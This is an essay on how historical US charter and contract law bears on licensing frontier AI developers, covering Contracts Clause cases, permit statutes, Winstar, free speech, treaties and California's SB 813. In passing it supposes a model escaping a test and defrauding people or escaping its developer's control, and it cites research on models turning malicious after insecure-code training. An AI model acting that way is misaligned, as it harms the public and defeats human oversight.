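A state that had reserved the power to alter charters could do something close to what New Hampshire had tried. A city owned shares in a company and elected four of its thirteen directors. A state law of 1867 raised the city's share to seven, a majority, and the other shareholders objected that the original terms had promised them nine seats. As a shareholder, the city had a better claim to its seats than New Hampshire's governor had, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law because the state had reserved the power to alter charters.

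The power also covered relations among shareholders. In *Looker v. Maynard* (1900), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Michigan law that let shareholders give all their votes to one candidate for director, so that a minority could win a seat. A case about Arkansas coal mines is closer to a new safety rule. An 1899 act required mining companies to weigh coal before screening it and to pay their miners by that weight. The Arkansas Judiciary records that the state's court upheld this new duty for companies chartered in Arkansas, noting that it applied only to the future and disturbed no vested rights.

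In Greenwood v. Freight Co. (1882), the Supreme Court considered outright repeal, the most drastic use of the power. The Marginal Freight Railway ran freight trains along the streets of Boston. In 1872 the Massachusetts legislature repealed its charter, created a new company, the Union Freight Railroad, and let it take over the old company's tracks if it paid for them. Greenwood, a shareholder in the old company, sued. Since 1831, however, Massachusetts law had made new charters subject to amendment or repeal "at the pleasure of the legislature".

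Justice Samuel Miller upheld the repeal without requiring the state to show that the company had done anything wrong. The company lost its corporate existence and its right to use the streets. Its shareholders kept their interest in everything it had bought and in the debts owed to it, and they were entitled to payment for the tracks. If a state used the same power on an AI developer, it could end the developer's permission to operate, but it would have to pay before taking over the data centre or the model.

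Repeal is therefore a strong legal power that a state may be unable to use. Massachusetts could repeal the old charter because it had another company ready to run the trains. A state whose hospitals rely on a single developer's model has no such replacement, and the developer knows this. The power to amend is more useful to such a state, because the state can add a duty without shutting off the model.

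In Shields v. Ohio (1877), the Supreme Court said that amendments to a charter must be reasonable, made in good faith and consistent with the charter's purpose. South Dakota and Oklahoma add that the change must do "no injustice" to the incorporators. A developer that had spent billions under the old terms would quote those words against an expensive new duty. Shields also shows a way to bring old charters under newer law. Some Ohio railways with favourable early charters had merged, and the Court treated the merged railway as a new corporation, subject to the reserved power in Ohio's later constitution. The railway therefore had to accept a cap on its fares. A state with no reserved power over a company can still add one as a condition when the company comes back to ask for something.

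### Charles River Bridge and the meaning of silence

In 1785 Massachusetts chartered a company to build a bridge between Boston and Charlestown, where Harvard College had long held the right to a ferry. The charter let the company collect set tolls for forty years. In return the company had to keep the bridge in repair, pay Harvard £200 a year for the lost ferry income and hand the bridge to the state when the term ended. In 1792 the legislature authorised a second bridge, further west, and extended the first company's term to seventy years because the new bridge might reduce that company's income.

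Then in 1828 the legislature chartered the Warren Bridge, which reached the Boston shore about 800 feet from the old one and was to become free within a few years. Travellers switched to it. The old company kept every right its charter listed, but nobody needed to pay its tolls any more.

The company claimed two promises that the charter did not spell out. It said Harvard's ferry right had been exclusive and permanent, and had passed to the company. It also argued that a right to collect tolls for seventy years must include a promise not to license a free bridge nearby, because otherwise the right would be worthless.

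The case took almost nine years. The Supreme Court first heard it while Marshall was alive but could not reach a decision. Kutler's *Charles River Bridge v. Warren Bridge Company 11 Peters 420 (1837)* finds circumstantial evidence that Marshall favoured the new bridge. After his death the Court heard the case again, with Daniel Webster, who had also argued for Dartmouth's trustees, representing the old bridge. The Court ruled against the old bridge by four votes to three, according to EBSCO's *Charles River Bridge v. Warren Bridge*.

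The new chief justice, Roger Taney, wrote the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Charles River Bridge v. Warren Bridge*. He held that the ferry right had ended when the bridge replaced it, and that nothing in the bridge's charter carried it over. On the larger claim, he relied on an old rule that "nothing passes by implication" in a public grant. Marshall himself had reasoned that because the whole community has an interest in a state's power to tax, courts should not assume the state has given it up unless it clearly meant to. Taney thought the same was true of the power to improve a busy route, especially if a company claimed that the state had surrendered it for seventy years without saying so.

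He was also worried about the lawsuits that could follow. Canals and railways had taken traffic from the old turnpike roads. If every road charter contained an implied promise against competition, the turnpike companies could sue the railways, putting millions in investment at risk. Kutler thinks the case had more to do with the coming of railways than with two bridges in Boston.

Story dissented in *Proprietors of the Charles River Bridge v. Proprietors of the Warren Bridge*, and he had a good case. He argued that strict reading suited a king's gift to a favourite, but that this company had paid for its rights by building a bridge at its own risk. No sensible person would have invested in it if they believed the state could license a free bridge beside it the next day. He thought Massachusetts could have the Warren Bridge if it paid the old company for what it destroyed. Otherwise, he warned,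 investors would stop trusting public grants.

The 1792 extension is evidence for both sides. The legislature clearly believed it could authorise a competing bridge, which supports Taney, but it also thought the first company deserved something for its loss. Story seems right about fairness to these investors. His prediction held up less well, since Americans went on to build an enormous railway network with a great deal of private money. Many railways also got land and other public help, though, so their growth isn't a clean test of his prediction.

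Companies could protect themselves by asking for explicit terms. A later New York charter barred anyone from building another bridge within two miles, and the Supreme Court held the state to it. Under Taney's rule, a developer that wants the state to promise not to license its rivals or tighten its audits has to ask for that promise openly, which lets legislators see what they are giving away.

### The lottery that lost its charter

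Mississippi had banned lotteries since 1822. In 1867, under a provisional government after the Civil War, its legislature chartered a lottery company, the Mississippi Agricultural and Manufacturing Aid Society, for twenty-five years. The company paid $5,000 for the state university and agreed to pay $1,000 a year plus half a per cent of its ticket receipts. A year later a convention drafted a new state constitution that outlawed lotteries, including those already chartered, and in 1874 the attorney general sued to close the company. The state conceded that the company had fully obeyed its charter.

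This case was harder than Greenwood because the charter was not subject to a reserved power, as Levy explains in *Stone v. Mississippi 101 U.S. 814 (1880)*. The grant's language was also clear, so Taney's rule about silence did not help the state. A federal judge in Louisiana had recently ruled for the lottery company in a similar repeal case, according to Oxford University Press' *Louisiana State Lottery Co. v. Fitzpatrick*.

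The lottery company still lost in *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), where the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the company had only a licence. Chief Justice Morrison Waite wrote that the Constitution protects a contract only if the legislature had the authority to make it. A legislature cannot bargain away its power to protect public health and morals, he reasoned, because that power belongs to the people and later legislatures will need it. Anyone who accepts a lottery charter therefore knows, or ought to know, that the state may end it early, "whether it be paid for or not".

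Waite explained that the Court had let states sign away some of their power to tax because taxing, though necessary for governing, isn't itself governing. A state can therefore give up part of its revenue in a reasonable bargain. The distinction is useful but imprecise, and Waite admitted that nobody had fully defined this protective power, which lawyers call the police power. The Court later took the same view of a Kentucky lottery grant, calling it a gratuity that the state could revoke.

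Regulating a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would surely fall within a state's power to protect the public, so the state could probably tighten the safety terms of an AI licence even after promising not to. But a promise of stability is worth less to a developer if the state can override it by citing safety.

### The modern test

EBSCO's *Contracts clause* describes how the Court has since moved from reading the clause as a near-absolute ban towards weighing the state's interests against the rights of the parties. The turning point was Home Building and Loan Association v. Blaisdell (1934). During the Depression, Minnesota let courts give people who had lost their homes to foreclosure more time to buy them back, if they paid a reasonable rent in the meantime. The Court upheld this temporary emergency law by five votes to four.

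Levy's *Reserved Police Power* traces this decision back to Story, because the Court said that the "essential attributes of sovereign power" are implied in every contract. The connection is real, but the idea had nearly reversed by then. Story had said that a state must write the power into the grant to keep it, whereas after Blaisdell the state kept part of that power even if the grant didn't mention it.

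United States Trust Co. v. New Jersey (1977) shows that the clause still limits a state's power to break its own financial promises. In 1962 New York and New Jersey promised Port Authority bondholders to limit how much of the Authority's income would go to loss-making passenger railways. In 1974 both states repealed the promise to pay for public transport. The Court struck down the repeal 4–3. It said that a state may break its own contract only if doing so is reasonable and necessary for an important public purpose, and that judges should defer less to a state's judgment when the state stands to save money. The repeal failed this test because the states could have helped the railways in other ways and had known about the need for public transport in 1962.

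The current general test comes from Sveen v. Melin (2018). A court first decides whether a law substantially impairs a contract, considering how far it undermines the bargain, whether it upsets reasonable expectations, and whether the person affected could have protected or restored their rights. If the impairment is substantial, the court then decides whether the law is an appropriate and reasonable way to advance a significant and legitimate public purpose. Sveen concerned a Minnesota law under which divorce automatically cancels the naming of a spouse as a life insurance beneficiary. Mark Sveen had named his wife, Kaye Melin, before the law existed, and he died after their divorce without changing the form. The Court upheld the law at the first step, by eight votes to one, because Sveen could have undone its effect by sending in a new form. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, thought the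 modern approach had moved far from the words of the clause.

Lower courts have since applied the test to measures such as emergency rules for landlords during the pandemic. The Supreme Court considered a related question in New York v. New Jersey (2023), about an agreement between the two states to police the port of New York. The agreement did not mention withdrawal, and the Court unanimously let New Jersey leave. It relied on ordinary contract principles and the states' sovereignty, not the Contracts Clause, but like Taney it was unwilling to infer from silence that a state had permanently given up power.

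Suppose a state grants a developer a ten-year licence that promises two safety audits a year, and in the fourth year the legislature demands continuous monitoring. The developer would have to show a substantial impairment. That would be hard if the licence had warned of changes, and harder still if the industry had a history of regulation. In Energy Reserves Group v. Kansas Power and Light (1983), the Court treated such a history as a reason to expect further regulation. Even if the developer showed a substantial impairment, the state could cite public safety as its justification. The developer would have a much better chance if the state had promised it $500 million for a data centre and then refused to pay.

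The Contract Clause binds states but not Congress, so a federal licence would depend on its own statute and on decisions such as United States v. Winstar (1996).

### Whose promises the doctrine protected

In these cases, a company or its investors were usually trying to stop a state from changing the terms. Joseph Hopkinson, who made the closing argument for Dartmouth's trustees, complained that the state had imposed "new duties". The Court accepted a similar complaint in Allied Structural Steel Co. v. Spannaus (1978). When the company closed its Minnesota office, a new state law charged it about $185,000 for employees' pensions, on top of what it owed under its own pension plan.

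The Contracts Clause did much less to protect the duties that companies owed to the public. A state could enforce the duties in the original charter. Hopkinson accepted its right to insist that the trustees do what they had undertaken, and Justice Bushrod Washington, in a separate opinion in Dartmouth College, noted that a corporation could forfeit its charter through neglect or abuse. But the state had to be willing to enforce them. The Clause restrains laws that take away a contractual right, and a company has no reason to challenge a law that releases it from a duty.

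The Charles River company had promised to hand over its bridge after forty years, in about 1826. The extension of 1792 postponed the handover until 1856. This renegotiation favoured the company, and it could not be challenged under the Contracts Clause because both parties to the charter had agreed to it.

The doctrines that gave power back to the states don't fill this gap. A legislature that has reserved the right to amend a charter can use it to weaken a safety duty as easily as to strengthen one. Stone prevents a legislature from promising never to protect the public, but it doesn't require any legislature to protect the public. A government that depended on an AI developer could relax the developer's audit requirements without breaking any rule in these cases.

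A public promise is more likely to last if it is also made to someone who can sue. The Port Authority's bondholders won because they had their own contract, and they held the states to a bargain that both governments wanted to drop. Harvard might have had a similar claim if Massachusetts had released the bridge company from paying the college £200 a year. The people of Boston, who were waiting for the bridge itself, had no contract to enforce.

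## Choosing the legal form of an AI licence

The Dartmouth College case depended on whether a royal charter was a contract, a question nobody had settled when George III granted the charter. A legislature that licenses frontier developers can settle the question in advance by making the licence a contract, a permit under a statute, or a permit with a few contractual promises attached. The choice determines whom the conditions bind, who may change them and what each side owes if it breaks them.

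### Contract, permit or both

The ten-year licence in the earlier example provides for two safety audits a year. Suppose that in its fourth year the government learns that foreign spies are stealing model weights and wants inspectors in the data centre every week.

If the licence is a contract, the government needs the developer's consent to change its terms. The developer can refuse, or agree in return for a longer term. A contract also binds only the parties that sign it. In Smith's example, OpenAI trains its model in a data centre that Microsoft owns, so a contract with OpenAI alone would not give inspectors the right to enter. A party that breaks the contract normally owes damages. A court might also order the developer to do what it agreed to, but the usual remedy for contract claims against the US government is money.

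If the licence is a permit under a statute, the government can change the rule, and the developer must comply or stop the licensed activity. The statute binds everyone who carries on that activity, including companies that would never have signed a contract. A holder that breaks a condition risks a fine, suspension or loss of its permit. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Modification and revocation of licenses* allows it to revoke a licence over a material false statement in the application. The government risks less, because a court can cancel an unlawful decision but will rarely make the regulator pay for the business that the holder lost.

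The third form puts the safety duties in a permit and the government's promises to the developer in a separate contract. The government could then order weekly inspections under the statute, but would still have to keep its promises about, for example, electricity or a minimum volume of purchases.

Any form of permit requires legislation. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that no existing federal agency has the power to approve frontier models. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court required agencies to have clear authority from Congress for rules of major economic or political significance. Since Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), courts have also stopped deferring to an agency's own reading of its powers. An AI statute should therefore state explicitly that the regulator may modify licences as well as grant them.

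### How three American statutes treat later changes

The Federal Power Act of 1920, which governs private dams, gives the licence holder the most protection of the three. Section 6, as printed in the U.S. Code, allows licences of up to fifty years. The regulator may alter a licence "only upon mutual agreement between the licensee and the Commission", after thirty days' public notice. Section 28 lets Congress amend the Act, but no amendment "shall affect any license theretofore issued" (U.S. Code, 2015). A later Congress could override section 28, because it is only a statute, but it would have to do so openly and might owe compensation.

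These terms suit a dam, which takes decades to pay for itself. The regulator softens them with clauses in new licences that let it reopen some conditions later, so the holder agrees to those changes in advance.

Congress once deleted even this promise, in what looks like a clerical accident. In February 1996 it deleted the last sentence of section 6, which required the filing of licence copies with the General Accounting Office. In October another act again deleted the section's last sentence, which by then was the one about mutual agreement. Congress restored that sentence in July 1998, so the section lacked the holder's main protection for almost two years.

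The Atomic Energy Act takes the opposite approach. Section 187, the U.S. Code's *Modification of license* provision, makes the terms of every licence "subject to amendment, revision, or modification" when Congress amends the Act or the regulator issues new rules. The holder doesn't have to consent. Anyone who builds a reactor therefore knows from the start that the safety standards may rise. The regulator later limited its own use of this power through its backfit rule.

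Under section 304 of the Communications Act of 1934, nobody can get a station licence without first having "waived any claim to the use of any particular frequency" because of previous use. The waiver began as an emergency measure. In November 1926 an Illinois court recognised a broadcaster's right to a frequency it had been using, and three weeks later Congress passed a resolution requiring every applicant to sign away any such right. The resolution also limited broadcasting licences to ninety days.

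Section 316 (U.S. Code, *Modification by Commission of station licenses or construction permits*) lets the regulator modify a station's licence if it judges that this will "promote the public interest, convenience, and necessity". The regulator must first give written notice and reasons, and allow at least thirty days for a protest. It can shorten the notice period where life or property is at risk. If there is a hearing, the regulator generally carries the burden of proof. In an early television case, *209 F.2d 286*, a federal appeals court confirmed that the regulator could change a licence without an application from the holder.

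Section 6 would be a poor template for the safety conditions of an AI licence, since nobody can say what a model will be able to do in five years, let alone fifty. Section 187 handles new technology well but gives the developer little assurance. Section 316 is probably the best starting point, because the state makes the final decision but has to give its reasons. An AI version of section 304 would also help, by having the developer accept that running a model for years gives it no right to keep running it, however many customers depend on it.

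### Winstar and the price of changing the law

The Contracts Clause does not stop Congress from breaking contractual promises in a federal licence. The leading answer to what happens if it does comes from the savings and loan crisis.

In the early 1980s hundreds of American savings institutions were insolvent. The federal fund that insured their depositors didn't have enough money to close them all, so regulators asked healthier institutions and outside investors to take them over. If the failing institution owed more than it owned, the combined business could fall below the legal minimum for capital on the day of the merger. Glendale Federal, for example, took over a Florida institution in 1981 whose debts exceeded its assets by $734 million.

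The regulators let the buyer record the shortfall as an asset called "supervisory goodwill", count it towards the required capital, and write it off over as long as forty years. The goodwill could not be used to pay depositors, but it kept the buyer within the rules while the buyer tried to earn enough to cover the shortfall. The arrangement also spared the government the immediate cost of a closure.

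In 1989 Congress passed a law that tightened capital standards and soon stopped institutions from counting this goodwill toward them. Many institutions that had been solvent on paper suddenly failed to meet the standards. Glendale, Winstar and Statesman sued. Glendale had survived by raising new private capital, but regulators had seized and liquidated Winstar's and Statesman's institutions.

In United States v. Winstar (1996), the government argued that regulators could not sign away Congress's power to change banking law unless they said so unmistakably. It also argued that a government isn't liable when a general law incidentally disrupts its contracts. The Supreme Court ruled against it by seven votes to two, though no opinion had a majority for all its reasoning. The most relevant reasoning here is in Justice David Souter's leading opinion, which read the contracts as promises to cover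 the loss if the capital rules changed, not as promises to keep the rules the same. Paying damages would leave Congress free to regulate, so the contracts did not surrender sovereign power. The second argument failed because the 1989 law was partly aimed at these contracts, so the government could not present the breach as an accident of general legislation.

The new capital rules therefore stood, and the government owed damages for breaking its promises. Working out the amount took years. In 2004 an appeals court upheld an award of about $381 million to Glendale for its losses from relying on the deal. The courts had refused to award the much larger profits Glendale said it would have made.

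A federal promise to an AI developer can thus require the government to pay compensation for changing the law without preventing the change. Under Souter's opinion, however, a developer that claimed back every fine it paid under a new safety law would in effect be asking for an exemption from that law, and a court would then require an unmistakable promise. The prospect of paying compensation may also discourage the government from acting at all. A treasury that faces a claim of unknown size will press the safety regulator to leave the conditions alone, so it makes sense to fix the compensation, or at least a maximum, in the original agreement.

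The wording of a reserved power matters too. In 1981 two oil companies paid $156 million for the right to explore off North Carolina. Their leases made them subject to certain future regulations but did not mention new statutes. In 1990 Congress passed a statute that delayed their project. The Supreme Court ordered the government to return the money in 2000, even though the companies might never have received permission to drill. Section 187 avoids this problem by naming amendments to the Act as well as new rules.

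### Would prior approval violate free speech?

A licence to release a model may also be a licence to publish, which would raise a First Amendment issue. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are rules that stop speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Mark and Scher still expect prior approval of AI models to survive a First Amendment challenge.

They doubt that model weights are speech. Courts would probably protect training algorithms, because engineers explain those to each other, but people don't read weights to learn what a colleague thinks. They do expect courts to protect the text that people produce with a model. Even so, they argue, a licensing scheme is an "administrative prior restraint", which is lawful if its standards are clear, decisions are prompt, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal.

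The last requirement is hard to reconcile with the kind of licence they have in mind. They model it on aircraft, drug and nuclear regulation, where the applicant has to show that the product is safe. The requirement comes from Freedman v. Maryland (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a film censorship scheme because, among other faults, it put the burden of proof on the exhibitor. A regulator could make the developer hand over its test results and then, if the regulator wanted to refuse permission, go to court and prove that the model was dangerous. But a regulator that couldn't tell whether a model was safe would have to allow its release, and that uncertainty is the main reason for requiring permission first.

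Freedman may also be narrower than they need. Maryland's censors were looking for obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect. The Court's safeguards were meant to get a film before a judge quickly, and don't obviously allow the government to hold back lawful speech.

The closest software precedent went against the government. Export rules required Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. In 1999 an appeals panel ruled that the scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and Bernstein had no proper way to get a court to review their decisions. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never produced a ruling, so the opinion is not binding. Mark and Scher can point to later decisions that upheld limits on software for defeating copy protection and for making untraceable guns. In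 those cases, the judges accepted that the rules targeted what the software did.

An AI developer would reply that a language model mostly produces text. Examiners would judge a model by its answers, and the developer would have to change those answers to pass. A condition aimed at one danger could also alter what a model says about everything else. Mark and Scher cite research in which models trained to write insecure code gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They accept that a court might call tests of a model's answers content-based. The government would then have to show that the rule served a compelling interest and was narrowly tailored to it.

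They think national security would be enough, and rely on Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups, even about settling disputes peacefully. But the ruling covered help given in coordination with those groups, not independent speech, and a developer who publishes a model for everyone isn't coordinating with such a group.

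In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expression, and a developer could argue that shaping its model's answers is expression too. But in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

Mark and Scher's claim is reasonable for a licence based on whether a model can break into computer networks or escape its developer's control, but much weaker for one based on what the model tells its users. At one point they call approval regulation "legally and constitutionally sound", which is too confident because the Supreme Court has not ruled on whether AI output is speech. The government's arrangement of summer 2026 would be hard to defend even by their reasoning, because it relied on a classified test and an unpublished framework.

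### Due process, property and unrelated conditions

Due process requires a fair procedure before the government takes away something a person is entitled to. In Bell v. Burson (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether the driver might be liable. A licensed developer would normally have a similar right. But officials may act first in an emergency, as when they seize diseased food, and Mark and Scher expect courts to allow the same for a dangerous model. The developer would still be entitled to a prompt hearing afterwards.

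They also recommend licences that lapse, because a permanent licence creates a permanent entitlement. Congress would need to state clearly that the licences lapse, because the general federal law on administrative procedure would otherwise keep a licence for a continuing activity in force until the agency decides on renewal, if the holder applied in time.

A smaller risk of individual deals is that a developer could sue over unequal treatment. In Village of Willowbrook v. Olech (2000), a village would not connect a homeowner to the water supply unless she gave it a 33-foot strip of her land, although it had asked her neighbours for 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her sue for irrational unequal treatment. A government that writes different audit terms for OpenAI and Anthropic should record its reasons.

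The Fifth Amendment also requires compensation when the government takes private property. An AI licence that makes a developer reveal trade secrets could conflict with this rule. Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984) concerned safety data that pesticide makers had to submit for registration. The Supreme Court held that disclosing the data could be a taking if the company had submitted it while the law promised secrecy, but not if it had submitted it under a later law that warned of disclosure. An AI licence that clearly reserves the right to disclose would protect the state in the same way. The protection isn't complete, because in Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015) the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special favour for which the government could demand part of the crop. It is debatable whether releasing a model is more like selling a dangerous pesticide or selling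 raisins, though for the strongest models the pesticide seems closer.

Finally, a condition should relate to the reason for requiring permission. The Nollan family wanted to replace a small house on the Californian coast, and the state would agree only if they let the public walk across their beach. The Supreme Court struck down the demand in 1987 because the state had justified the permit requirement as protecting the view from the road, and a path along the beach would not protect that view. The Court developed this rule for land, and it may not apply directly to an AI licence. Conditions on speech face a related rule. In 2013 the Court held that the government could not require health charities to adopt its position on prostitution in return for funding. A licence meant to prevent cyberattacks could sensibly require secure storage of model weights, but a duty to praise government policy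 would almost certainly be struck down.

### Sovereign parliaments and foreign investors

In Britain, Parliament can change any licence or contract by statute, and it can also cancel any compensation owed. In 1942 British forces destroyed the Burmah Oil Company's installations to keep them from the Japanese army. The country's highest court ruled in 1964 that the government owed the company compensation, but the next year Parliament abolished the claim retrospectively through the War Damage Act. The US Congress has less freedom, since the Supreme Court held in Lynch v. United States (1934) that it could not cancel veterans' insurance contracts merely to save money.

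British ministers' promises don't always bind them, even when Parliament passes no act to override them. During the First World War, the government promised the owners of a Swedish ship, the Amphitrite, that it could leave port if it carried an approved cargo, and then refused to let it go. A judge held in 1921 that the promise was unenforceable, because a government cannot contract away its freedom to act for the country's welfare. Lawyers have since criticised the rule as too broad. A developer today could complain to the European Court of Human Rights, which treats some licences as possessions, but no British court could strike down an act that overrode its licence.

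A foreign developer may have a further remedy that neither Parliament nor Congress can remove by itself. Many countries have signed investment treaties that let investors from one country take another's government to international arbitration. The investor usually claims that the state took its investment without compensation or treated it unfairly. Some treaties also cover broken contracts.

A government that changes its terms may have to compensate the companies affected, as Germany did over its nuclear plants. In 2010 it extended the working lives of its reactors, but in 2011, after the Fukushima disaster, it ordered early closures. The Swedish state company Vattenfall brought a treaty claim for more than €4 billion. It dropped the claim in 2021, when Germany agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion, including about €1.4 billion to Vattenfall. The treaty wasn't the only pressure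 on Germany, because its constitutional court had already found that some compensation was due.

Arbitrators have been more tolerant of ordinary regulation. When a Canadian company, Methanex, challenged a Californian ban on a petrol additive, the tribunal ruled in 2005 that a fair and non-discriminatory law for a public purpose did not normally require compensation, unless the government had given the investor specific commitments. A promise made to attract a foreign developer, such as ten years without new audits, is therefore the clause most likely to support a claim. The state can reduce this risk by putting its right to change the safety duties in the same document as its promises.

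Companies can also arrange their ownership to gain a treaty's protection. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company, then used Hong Kong's treaty with Australia to challenge the Australian plain packaging law for cigarettes. The tribunal dismissed the case in 2015 because the company had reorganised when the dispute was foreseeable. An AI developer that restructured before a dispute was foreseeable might get a hearing.

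### The limits of contract alone

A contract is still attractive because it can start within a month. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent supervisor inside each frontier company, with the power to halt a training run or release, set up by contract at first. It compares this with the New York clearing house, which examined its member banks and could expel them before the United States had a central bank. Bank supervision was later established by statute.

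They acknowledge that a developer can refuse to sign such a contract. One that has signed can withdraw when the supervisor is about to stop work worth years of effort, restructure so that the model belongs to a company that never signed, or move the work to a country the contract doesn't reach. OpenAI's 2025 agreements with two state governments came out of a restructuring that needed official consent, and a government can't count on having that leverage over every developer.

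Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest strengthening the contract by setting out what happens on withdrawal and by having insurers, investors and cloud companies require supervision before they provide cover, money or computing power. They would also delay the binding stops until a set number of developers had signed, so that the first to sign wouldn't fall behind its rivals. They expect these measures to work only with willing companies and conclude that lasting oversight needs a statute.

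A statute doesn't stop a developer from moving abroad either, but it can apply to anyone who offers a model to the country's residents, wherever it was trained. To escape the statute, the developer would have to give up the country's market as well as its premises there. The threat of losing the market is weaker in a small country that depends on the model.

### Matching the form to the situation

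The table assumes that the government has already decided to license.

| Situation | Suitable form | Who can change the terms? | What does a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no licensing statute yet, and the main developers are willing to sign | A short contract that ends when a statute takes effect | Both parties together | Damages from either side; the developer may also lose benefits tied to the contract |
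| Safety duties must bind unwilling developers and keep up with new models | A permit modelled on sections 187 and 316 | The legislature, or the regulator after notice and a chance to object | The holder risks fines, suspension or loss of permission; a court may cancel an unlawful decision by the state |
| The state wants one developer to make a large, specific investment | A permit for the safety duties, with a separate contract for electricity, purchases or similar promises | The state can change the duties; changing the promises takes agreement or payment | Penalties for breaking the duties; damages, preferably capped, for breaking the promises |
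| The developer is foreign, or could hold its investment through a treaty country | A permit with few individual promises and an express power to change the duties | The legislature or regulator, subject to any treaty | Penalties for the holder; possible arbitration and compensation for the state |
| A US condition affects what a model may say | A narrow permit with published standards, a short deadline and quick access to a court | Congress or the regulator, within the First Amendment | Penalties for the holder if the condition is valid; a court may strike the condition down |

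## Settling what the developer receives and who gains leverage over time

A government that puts safety duties in a permit and its own promises in a contract still has to decide what to promise and when to deliver it. The timing matters as much as the amount, because a developer that has already received everything it was promised has little reason to keep its side of the bargain.

### Why offer anything in return

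A state with a large market can make AI developers meet conditions in return only for the right to sell there, just as cities let restaurants sell meals if they keep their kitchens clean. Illinois did this in 2026 with SB 315, which requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, although it offered them no obvious reward.

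Giving the developer something in return for a duty is more useful when the duty is expensive or the developer could easily go elsewhere. A developer that gains nothing from a costly condition can lobby against it every year, and it only has to win once. If it would lose something valuable along with the condition, it has a reason to leave the condition alone.

Giving a developer a benefit in return for a duty only works if the benefit continues and depends on the developer meeting the duty. Suppose a state gives a developer land and grid connections worth $500 million upfront, in return for ten years of audits. By the third year, the developer already has the land and connections, and the audits only cost it money. If the state instead takes $50 million a year off the developer's electricity bill for as long as it passes its audits, the developer would lose that discount by failing one.

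A state can offer market access on better terms without lowering its standards, for example by promising a quick decision. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) accepts that the most capable models should undergo a federal evaluation before release, though it would leave the decision to release with the developer. It also calls for a deadline, after which the developer could release the model even if the evaluators hadn't finished. This is reasonable, but a government could then weaken the evaluation requirement without repealing it, by cutting the evaluators' budget until they missed every deadline.

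Power and land are attractive to developers because data centres need large amounts of both. In January 2025 President Biden ordered federal agencies to lease sites for AI data centres, with conditions on clean power, security and the evaluation of models developed there. President Trump revoked the order six months later. A signed lease would have protected these conditions better than an order that the next president could cancel.

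Public contracts are a benefit that the state can withhold each time it buys. OpenAI suggests that federal agencies stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. The threat to stop buying is strongest while the agencies can still manage without the developer's model.

Congress can also relieve developers of differing state laws. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft statute (Ball, 2025), combines transparency duties with a three-year national "learning period" meant to avoid a patchwork of AI rules. OpenAI proposes federal rules on audits, incident reporting and security, and wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks once those rules are in place. But a later Congress could repeal the developers' duties and keep the ban on state laws. A careful drafter would make the ban lapse automatically if the duties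 did.

### Certification in return for legal protection

Tort law lets people sue those who have wrongfully harmed them, but it isn't clear how far an AI developer is liable when a customer uses its model to hurt someone else. The most developed proposal for an exchange, Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), would let developers accept supervision in return for more certainty about that liability.

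Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license several private bodies to write safety and security standards. A developer could choose one of them, meet its standards and undergo an annual audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort over other people's misuse of its models. The developer would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body withdrew its certificate. The commission would check the private bodies and could revoke the licence of one that ignored a developer's violations.

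Ball compares AI with the telephone network. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, because people use telephones for almost everything and the company can't answer for all of it. He thinks the problem is worse for AI, because liability often depends on whether a company could have foreseen the harm, and it is hard to say what harm a company that sells intelligence could not have foreseen. He would still hold a developer liable if its own model escaped from a test and started defrauding people.

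The plan has the right structure for a lasting condition, because the protection continues from year to year and stops when the developer breaks the rules. But the state doesn't control how much the protection is worth. If courts decide that developers are rarely liable for misuse, it is worth very little and developers can leave the scheme. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that tort liability is inadequate for governing frontier AI and in some respects makes matters worse. If he is right, the public gives up little by waiving that liability, but the developer also gains little. Victims would also bear some of the loss, since a person harmed by a fraudster with no money would have nobody else to sue.

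California tried to put a version of this exchange into law. In *Putting Private Governance into Action*, a post on Ball's blog Hyperdimensional, the protection covered all tort liability in the state. Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, SB 813, was almost as generous at first. The March 2025 version gave "civil immunity" for harm caused by certified models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

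That protection shrank at each stage. By May 2025, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification would only create a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. In January 2026, the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) no longer listed the presumption among the bill's provisions. Opponents at that point included both California's Chamber of Commerce and the state's consumer lawyers. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives".

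The governor signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations, a term the FRONTIER Act also uses for its auditors. Developers do not have to hire one. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by its model, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

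Very little of the promised protection survived. A court would probably have considered a good audit anyway, as evidence that the developer had been careful, and an audit that found serious faults could help the person suing. The act may still be useful because it starts to build the profession of auditors that mandatory rules will need. Senator McNerney's office presents it as a voluntary and flexible framework. But developers now get little protection in return for being audited, and one that dislikes its audit can stop commissioning them.

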